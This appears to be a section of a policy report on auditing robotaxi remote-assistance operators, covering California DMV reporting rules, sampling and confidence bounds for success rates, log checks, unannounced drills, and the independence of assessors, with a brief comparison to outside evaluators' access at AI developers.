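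That all seven stayed silent is weak evidence for any of these motives. If a low request rate won customers, the company with the lowest rate would have a reason to publish it, and its rivals would then look bad unless they published theirs. That hasn't happened, which may be because every company's figures are embarrassing, because customers wouldn't trust a number based on the company's own definition, or because rivals would learn more from it than customers would.

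### What California requires now

Under the new rules, companies must send the California DMV a monthly report on vehicles immobilised in a travel lane. This requirement began 120 days after the rules took effect, which would be late August 2026 if they took effect on adoption. For each case, the company must report the time and place, the speed limit, how many minutes the vehicle stood there before a person drove it, and whether it blocked an emergency vehicle or stopped on rail tracks.

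The most useful entry for judging remote operators lists what the company tried before anyone moved the vehicle by hand, because remote assistance is one of the options. If a company reports 15 immobilisations in a month and lists remote assistance as tried in 12, then advice did not get the vehicle going again in those 12 cases, though in some of them staying put may have been right.

Nobody can calculate a success rate from those 12 cases, because a car that drives off after good advice generally doesn't count as immobilised. The form is slightly confusing on this point, because it lists a command from a remote assistant as one of the ways a vehicle left the lane. If only some companies report such cases, their totals will be as hard to compare as their disengagement counts were.

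In the safety case, the DMV asks for only a "broad summary" of what triggers a request and how long a response takes. It asks for an average and a maximum only for latency, the delay on the link. A company could therefore report a maximum latency of half a second and say that operators usually answer within seconds, without disclosing that some requests waited ten minutes. The company must, however, describe the tests that show its operations can cope with delays on the link.

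Companies must also explain how they assign requests and decide how many assistants to have available. After the San Francisco power cut, this requirement may be the most valuable part of the remote assistance rules. Assistants must be trained and assessed for each type of request, but the DMV sets no minimum score.

None of these provisions requires a success rate. The California DMV could still ask for one, because it may request any further information it needs to judge a vehicle's safety. It may also consult outside experts when it reviews a safety case.

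California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026) records three rounds of written comments on its proposals between April 2025 and February 2026. Commenting on the amended text, San Francisco's transport agency, SFMTA, urged the DMV to also require monthly figures on how quickly emergency crews and dispatchers get through to remote staff. Companies would have reported how many calls connected within 30 seconds, one minute or two minutes. The final rules require companies to answer within 30 seconds, but their monthly reports do not include these times. This omission is unfortunate because the figures would have shown the slow responses that an average conceals.

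The public may see only part of what the DMV receives. A company has to mark what it considers confidential, justify each redaction and supply a redacted version of its documents. Anyone can request the redacted version under California's public records law. Since Waymo and May Mobility told a senator that their request rates were confidential, they would probably redact similar figures in their DMV filings.

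Robotaxi companies must also meet the requirements of a separate state regulator, the Public Utilities Commission. Inside Global Tech notes that the new rules do not change those requirements. Waymo gave its figures on the power cut in a filing to that commission.

### Duties elsewhere

The United States has no federal standard for remote assistance, according to the senator's staff, and NHTSA's crash reports do not make up for the lack of one. The new UN regulation relies on a safety case, as California does.

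Germany's Road Traffic Act goes further on record-keeping. Since 2021 it has required the keeper of a driverless vehicle to store data whenever the remote supervisor intervenes and in accidents and near misses. The data include how often the supervisor approved an alternative manoeuvre and the delay on the communication link. The federal motor transport authority can demand these data, which would give it much of what it needs to calculate a success rate, although someone would still have to judge which approvals were correct. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes it an offence for companies to give regulators false safety information or to withhold safety information from them.

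### Public release or confidential submission

A regulator that receives figures in confidence can ask for far more detail than a company would publish, including its peak capacity and its results for each hazard. It can also require every company to use the same definition. The California DMV can suspend a company's permit for giving misleading information.

Confidential submission works badly if the regulator sees only what the company chooses to show. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian, who landed in the path of a driverless car operated by General Motors' subsidiary Cruise. The Cruise car stopped, then moved off and dragged the pedestrian 20 feet. The California State Assembly reports that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) revoked Cruise's permit after claims that the company had paused its video of the incident before the dragging. The DMV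 also used to learn about immobilised cars only from news reports and social media.

When a company publishes its intervention figures, other people can compare them with their own records. A fire department knows how long it waited for a robotaxi to move, and a school district has cameras on its buses. Austin's school district had counted two dozen violations before the public learned that a remote agent had played a part in one.

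But a published figure also becomes a target. If newspapers rank companies by requests per mile, the easiest way for a company to improve its rank is to make its cars request help less often. A company can also raise a published success rate by counting more easy cases as demands. A regulator would first have to define what counts as a demand, and would also have to check for missed demands.

Publishing a success rate properly also reveals some of what companies want to protect. Suppose a company reports that its operators resolved 405 of 412 demands in six months. Readers need both numbers to judge the evidence. But if the company also publishes its mileage for that period, say 20 million miles, rivals can work out that a demand arose about every 49,000 miles.

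The company could avoid this by publishing only the confidence bound, about 0.97 for that record, and giving the counts to the regulator. Readers would have to trust the regulator's check, but they would know what the safety case could reasonably claim for the demands the company had found.

The trade-secret argument is much weaker for drill results than for figures on real requests. A centre that reports 20 failures in 4,032 dangerous drills doesn't reveal to rivals how often its cars need help, because the company decides how many drills to run. The company could still withhold the drill scenes so that operators don't learn them. A company that wanted to show the public how well its operators perform could start with drill results.

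## How independent assessors could check the figures

Even if a company published its success rate, the figure would be based on its own logs and definitions. An independent assessor, a person or body outside the developer's control that examines the safety case and its evidence, could check it. Some would say the assessor should audit how the company trains its operators and runs its control room instead of checking success rates.

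### Auditing training and procedures

The best argument for checking a company's training and process is that dangerous failures are too rare to count. A company with 100 cars would need about 16 years of ordinary operation to support a rate of 0.99, and its software would change many times before then. An auditor can check the training in a few days, before any car carries a passenger. On this view, competent people following a sound process are the only assurance a small company can offer.

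According to McNamara, Waymo's agents must pass a test for each type of request they handle and recertify every six months, and the software locks them out of tools they aren't certified to use. Wempe says Motional's training takes about 60 days, including practice on a closed course. An auditor could pick 50 answers from a log and check whether each operator held the right certificate that day. If several did not, the company's controls failed, even if no one was hurt.

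Guidance for such audits is growing. MITRE (2025), a US non-profit research organisation, visited leading operations centres and identified seven elements that a safe centre needs, listing remote assistance first. *AVSC Best Practice for ADS Remote Assistance Training and Human Factors* (SAE International, 2026), which the industry consortium AVSC released in August 2026, covers how to train, qualify and assess remote assistants.

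### TÜV SÜD's audit of Waymo

The main public example is the 2025 audit of Waymo by TÜV SÜD, a German testing and certification company. Waymo announced that it was the first autonomous driving company to complete independent audits of both its remote assistance and its safety case programme. The audits took several months. For remote assistance, TÜV SÜD reviewed training and working practices and spent several days on site watching operations. McNamara adds that the audit covered cybersecurity and whether agents were assisting the vehicles rather than driving them remotely.

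TÜV SÜD confirmed that Waymo's policies and practices followed the best practice on remote assistance that AVSC published in November 2023. That 25-page document defines remote assistance, describes how to set it up, gives examples of situations that might trigger a request, and suggests training to consider. In the other audit, TÜV SÜD examined how Waymo manages its safety case by reading its policies and interviewing staff to see whether they applied them.

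Waymo published the scope and conclusions of the audits but no success rate, and it has not said whether TÜV SÜD tested one. The auditors may have looked at the correctness scores Waymo keeps on its agents, but nobody outside the company and its auditors can tell.

The 2023 best practice is also poorly suited to assessing a safety credit. AutoVision News reports that it treats remote assistance as not critical to safety, because the vehicle remains fully responsible for driving safely. A company that credits its operators with preventing harm rejects that assumption for at least some cases, so it can't justify the credit by conforming to the document.

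The companies under audit also help to write the standard. AVSC's core members in 2023 included Waymo, Aurora, Motional and Zoox, according to AutoVision News. All members must agree before the consortium publishes a best practice, as SAE Update (2024) explains, so any one of them can block a requirement. The advice can still be good, since these companies know the work better than anyone, but a regulator shouldn't expect this process to produce a demanding pass mark.

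About two months after Waymo announced the audit, one of its agents gave the wrong answer about the Austin school bus. The error shows that a programme can follow the best practice and still produce a dangerous answer, and the public can't judge from the audit how often that happens. A single error is not enough to show that the audit was careless.

When TÜV SÜD reviewed Waymo's programme for emergency services in 2024, it took part in closed-course tests of whether the cars recognised officers' instructions and handled active accident scenes, according to CleanTechnica's *Waymo Leads the Way Again with 1st First Responder Program* (2024). An assessor could also test remote operators.

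An audit of procedures is still worth having because it can reveal a shortage of night-shift staff before a power cut happens. A success rate from quiet months would never reveal that shortage. But if a safety case claims a figure of 0.99, somebody also has to check that figure.

### Definitions and logs

The assessor and the company should agree on definitions before either sees any results. In the invented month described earlier, the success rate ranged from 60% to 99.9% depending on which cases the company counted, so a company that chose its definition after seeing the results could pick the one that gave the highest rate. They should define a demand, a correct answer and a late answer, and decide how to treat requests that the car withdraws. The assessor can lodge a dated copy of the agreement with the regulator.

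Next, the assessor needs the raw logs, not a summary, but some may no longer exist. May Mobility permanently deletes its logs when their retention periods end, according to DuPuis, and Motional also keeps its records for a limited time. An assessor who arrives a year late may find only the sessions that the company saved because something went wrong. The company should therefore agree to keep all its logs from the start of the assessment period. It could also send the assessor a cryptographic fingerprint of each day's log, a short code that would no longer match if anyone later edited the log.

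Then the assessor tests the logs for gaps by comparing records that different systems produced:

| Record | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| The vehicles' own logs | Requests that never reached the operators' database |
| Network and server records | Dropped connections, and delays that the centre's clock missed |
| Operators' logins | Sessions that nobody logged, or that two people ran on one account |
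| Staff rosters | Answers from someone who was off duty |

The companies already hold much of this. According to Interiano, Aurora links every recorded session to one specialist's user ID and tells specialists to leave their workstations during breaks. An answer logged during a specialist's break would suggest that a clock was wrong or an account was shared.

Even a small gap in the records matters because the missing requests could include many of the wrong answers. Suppose a company's cars recorded 40,200 answered requests in a year, but its operators' database contains only 40,000. The missing 200 are 0.5% of the total. If 1,000 of the 40,000 were demands and operators got 2% of those wrong, there were only 20 wrong answers among them, and the missing 200 could easily include another 20. The assessor should count any missing demand as a failure until the company produces the record. This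 may be unfair to a company that lost records through a hardware fault, but without the rule companies could benefit from losing records.

### The assessor's own sample

Tesla and Waymo both audit samples of their operators' sessions. An assessor who checked only those sessions would learn whether the company had scored them fairly, but not whether they were typical. The assessor should therefore draw a new sample, using random numbers chosen after the company has handed over the logs.

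A simple random sample of 600 of the 40,000 sessions in the example would waste most of the assessor's effort, because only about 15 would be demands. The assessor can instead use location, speed and sensor data to separate urgent sessions, such as those near school buses or in fast traffic, from routine ones. Suppose this puts 1,000 sessions in the urgent group, all of them demands, and 39,000 in the routine group. The assessor then draws 300 from each group.

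Routine sessions need checking because the sorting will make mistakes. If reviewers find one demand among the 300 sampled routine sessions, the best estimate is that the whole routine group contains about 130 demands. The exact 95% interval is wide, from about 3 to 720, so the assessor would have to improve the sorting or review more sessions.

Assessors can't simply pool the two samples, because each urgent session represents about three others like it and each routine session represents 130. If operators got 2% of the urgent sample wrong and 1% of the routine sample, the error rate across all answers would be about 1.0%, not 1.5%. That overall rate helps estimate how often wrong answers create new hazards, but the safety credit for remote intervention depends on the error rate on demands alone.

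Two reviewers then score each session separately. Before they start, someone removes the company's verdict, any coaching notes, and the recording of what happened afterwards. Each reviewer writes down the right answer and the deadline before looking at the operator's reply. A third reviewer settles disagreements. The assessor can include a few sessions with known answers to test the reviewers. At 20 minutes a session, 600 sessions would take each of the two reviewers 200 hours, or about five working weeks.

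The assessor compares the results with the company's only after this. If the company had marked only two of six wrong answers as wrong, its error count would probably be too low, though six cases are too few to estimate by how much.

### Six wrong answers in 300

Suppose the reviewers find that 6 of the 300 urgent sessions ended in a wrong or late answer, so the observed success rate is 98%. The exact 95% interval works like the exact binomial bound, but it has two limits and allows a 2.5% chance of error at each.

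| | Error rate | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Observed | 2.0% | 98.0% |
| Exact 95% interval | 0.7% to 4.3% | 95.7% to 99.3% |
| Confidence bound (95%, one-sided) | At most 3.9% | At least 96.1% |

A success rate of 99% lies inside the interval, so the sample doesn't disprove the company's claim. Operators with a true success rate of 99% would make six or more errors in 300 about 8% of the time, so the company might reasonably say that it had been unlucky.

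But a safety case has to show that the credit is justified, so a result that doesn't disprove it is not enough. The bound supports a credit of about 0.96. In the fleet with 100 demands per million hours, this means assuming four unresolved demands instead of one. A sample of 300 can support 0.99 only if it contains no errors, and with six errors the company would need a sample of about 1,180.

The claim would fail here however the disputed sessions were counted. Suppose the two reviewers agreed that four answers were wrong and disagreed about five more, and the third reviewer judged two of those five to be wrong. Counting none of the disputed answers as errors gives a bound of 0.970, and counting all of them gives 0.948. An assessor should report both bounds, because a claim is weak if it depends on who settled the disputes.

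The interval would be wider if the errors clustered by operator. Its full width applies even though the assessor has reviewed nearly a third of the year's 1,000 demands, because the safety case uses the rate to predict how operators will do next year. Reviewing that large a share would justify a narrower interval if the question were only how they did last year.

### Demands without a request

Re-scoring can't reveal missed demands, so the assessor also has to search driving that produced no session.

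The assessor can start with outside records, matching the cars' positions against road closures, school bus camera footage and emergency calls. The assessor could also run the recorded sensor data through newer software and note where it would have requested help. Reviewers would then judge whether the car needed human help in each case.

Two searches also give an estimate of how many cases both of them missed:

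estimated total = found by first search × found by second search / found by both

If the first search finds 24 missed demands, the second finds 20, and 12 appear in both, the estimated total is 24 × 20 / 12 = 40. The searches found 32 different cases, so about eight remain undiscovered. Ecologists estimate fish populations in a similar way, by marking some fish and counting how many of them turn up in the next catch.

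The method assumes that a case found in one search is no more likely than any other case to be found in the second. That is doubtful here, because a car that drives through a line of cones is easy to find by any method. When both searches tend to find the same obvious cases, the estimate is too low, so the assessor should treat 40 as closer to a minimum.

In the example, the fleet then had 1,040 demands in the year, not counting requests that the cars withdrew. Operators answered 1,000 of them and, judging by the sample, got about 980 right and on time. The success rate is therefore about 98% for answered demands but about 94% for all demands. A company that reported only the 98% would leave out the 40 demands that operators didn't answer, which are about two-thirds of the failures.

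### Drills the company does not schedule

The assessor should also run unannounced drills. McNamara writes that Waymo already trains agents on recordings of real events, so an assessor might be able to use the same equipment to show agents scenes they have never seen. The assessor can tell the standby supervisor about a drill as it starts. A week or two of notice, as federal railroad inspectors once gave, would let a company put its best people on the shift.

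If operators do better in the drills than in the re-scored demands, the assessor should use the lower figure until somebody finds out why.

### Who controls the assessment

A company that hires its own assessor can hire a different one next year, which may discourage the assessor from reporting a bad result. Instead, the company could pay the fee into a fund that the regulator manages, and the regulator could choose the assessor. If the company pays directly, it should at least fix the fee in advance and commit to several years, so that the assessor doesn't lose the contract over a bad result. Waymo does not say in its announcement who paid TÜV SÜD or who decided what the auditors would see.

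The company also shouldn't decide which sessions the assessor reviews, which operators may talk to the assessor, or when the report comes out. It can fairly ask to check a draft for trade secrets and security risks. A deadline of, say, 30 days would give it time to do that without letting it delay a bad result until the next software release makes the findings look out of date.

Two AI developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, had to settle similar terms in the autumn of 2026, when both let outside evaluators into their offices to examine their models and safety practices. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) argues that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate, and announces "employee-like access" for a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) gives some of the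 terms of that access. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms that Transluce, another non-profit, agreed with OpenAI for a six-week pilot.

| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Similar to Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | Selected models and evaluations, and OpenAI decides on further requests |
| Control over findings | Anthropic has no veto | Transluce has editorial control, but can't publish results on internal-only models |
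| Redactions | Anthropic decides what falls into agreed categories | OpenAI can request them for non-public information |
| What the evaluator may reveal | Whether Anthropic redacted anything, and whether it mattered | Which requests OpenAI refused, and whether its restrictions affected the conclusions |

Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI, but OpenAI covers computing costs and has to approve the staff taking part. Disputes can go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which also receives the unredacted report. An assessor of remote operations could likewise send an unredacted report to the regulator, so the regulator would know what the public version left out.

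NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes critics who said OpenAI gave its evaluators too little access, partly because none of them could read its internal messaging system. One group has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who isn't on an approved list. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators. A similar restriction on conversations would damage an assessment of a remote operations centre, because an operator who nearly gave a wrong answer may be the only person who knows about it.

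Generous access doesn't guarantee an informative report. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. The evaluators could still publish their main conclusions about risk and disagree with the company in public. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that catastrophic risks from the models in question were low but, contrary to the company's view, finds it plausible that the models had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

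A robotaxi company has less excuse for heavy redaction, because the main finding is a count. The contract should list the results that the company can never redact, starting with how many demands the assessor re-scored and how many of those failed.

### What the public could see

Publishing the result of an assessor's sample doesn't reveal how often the company's cars need help. The assessor chooses the size of the sample, so "6 failures in 300 demands" reveals only that the company had at least 300. A public summary for the example might read like this:

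| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Period and software | One year, with the versions in use |
| Demands re-scored | 300, of which 6 failed |
| Confidence bound | 0.961 |
| If reviewers' disputes all went one way | 0.948 to 0.970 |
| Missed demands | About 4% of all demands, probably more |
| Log records missing | 0.5% |
| Credit claimed | 0.99 |
| Credit supported | None above 0.96, and less once missed demands count |
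| Access refused or text redacted | A list, with reasons |

A rival could not learn from any of this how many operators the company employs or where its software performs poorly. The summary should also give drill results and the share of answers that came too late. Results for each hazard would be useful too, but a company could fairly object to publishing, for example, that its operators do worst at railway crossings, because someone malicious could exploit it. The company should give the regulator the results for each hazard in confidence, along with its peak capacity.

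### Cutting and withdrawing credit

The credit a safety case gives its remote operators may stop being justified within months. The industry accepts in general that checking must continue. SAE International's *AVSC Best Practice for Continuous Monitoring and Improvement after Deployment* (2023) describes how companies can monitor safety once their vehicles are in service, and Waymo (2025) says it validates its predictions with performance data from the road. A safety case should state in advance which results would reduce the operators' credit, because a company that is expanding will be tempted to explain away poor results.

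One simple rule is to add each new sample to the earlier ones, provided nothing important has changed, and cut the credit when the combined bound falls below it. Suppose earlier samples found 5 failures in 1,200 demands. That gives a bound of 0.991, which supports a credit of 0.99. A new sample with 6 failures in 300 demands brings the total to 11 in 1,500 and lowers the bound to about 0.988, so the company loses its credit of 0.99.

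Pooled results are slow to show a change if the earlier record is long, so the assessor also needs an alarm based on the latest sample alone. An alarm set at seven or more failures in a sample of 300 would go off only about 3% of the time if the true failure rate were 1%. If the rate had doubled to 2%, each sample would have only a 39% chance of setting it off. The assessor might therefore miss the change for two or three rounds, and only larger samples would really solve this.

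Some events justify cutting the credit without any calculation. After a wrong answer like the one in Austin, the company should stop claiming credit for school buses until it has found the cause and tested the fix, though it may keep the credit for other hazards. If it introduces a new operator screen or assigns more cars to each operator, it should also suspend credit based on old data until drills show that performance has held up.

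The assessor should withdraw the credit altogether if the evidence can't be trusted, for example because the company deleted sessions or warned its operators about drills. The true success rate might still be excellent, but nobody could show it. The assessor should also withdraw the credit if the operators' job changes, say from giving advice to remote driving, because the old record measured a different task.

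A company whose credit is cut can still keep its cars on the road. If the credit falls from 0.99 to 0.96, the company can keep the same residual rate by reducing its demands by three-quarters, perhaps by avoiding fast roads or known construction zones. Even a company with no credit can run its cars wherever they can stop safely without help, and its operators' answers there would supply the data for a new claim.
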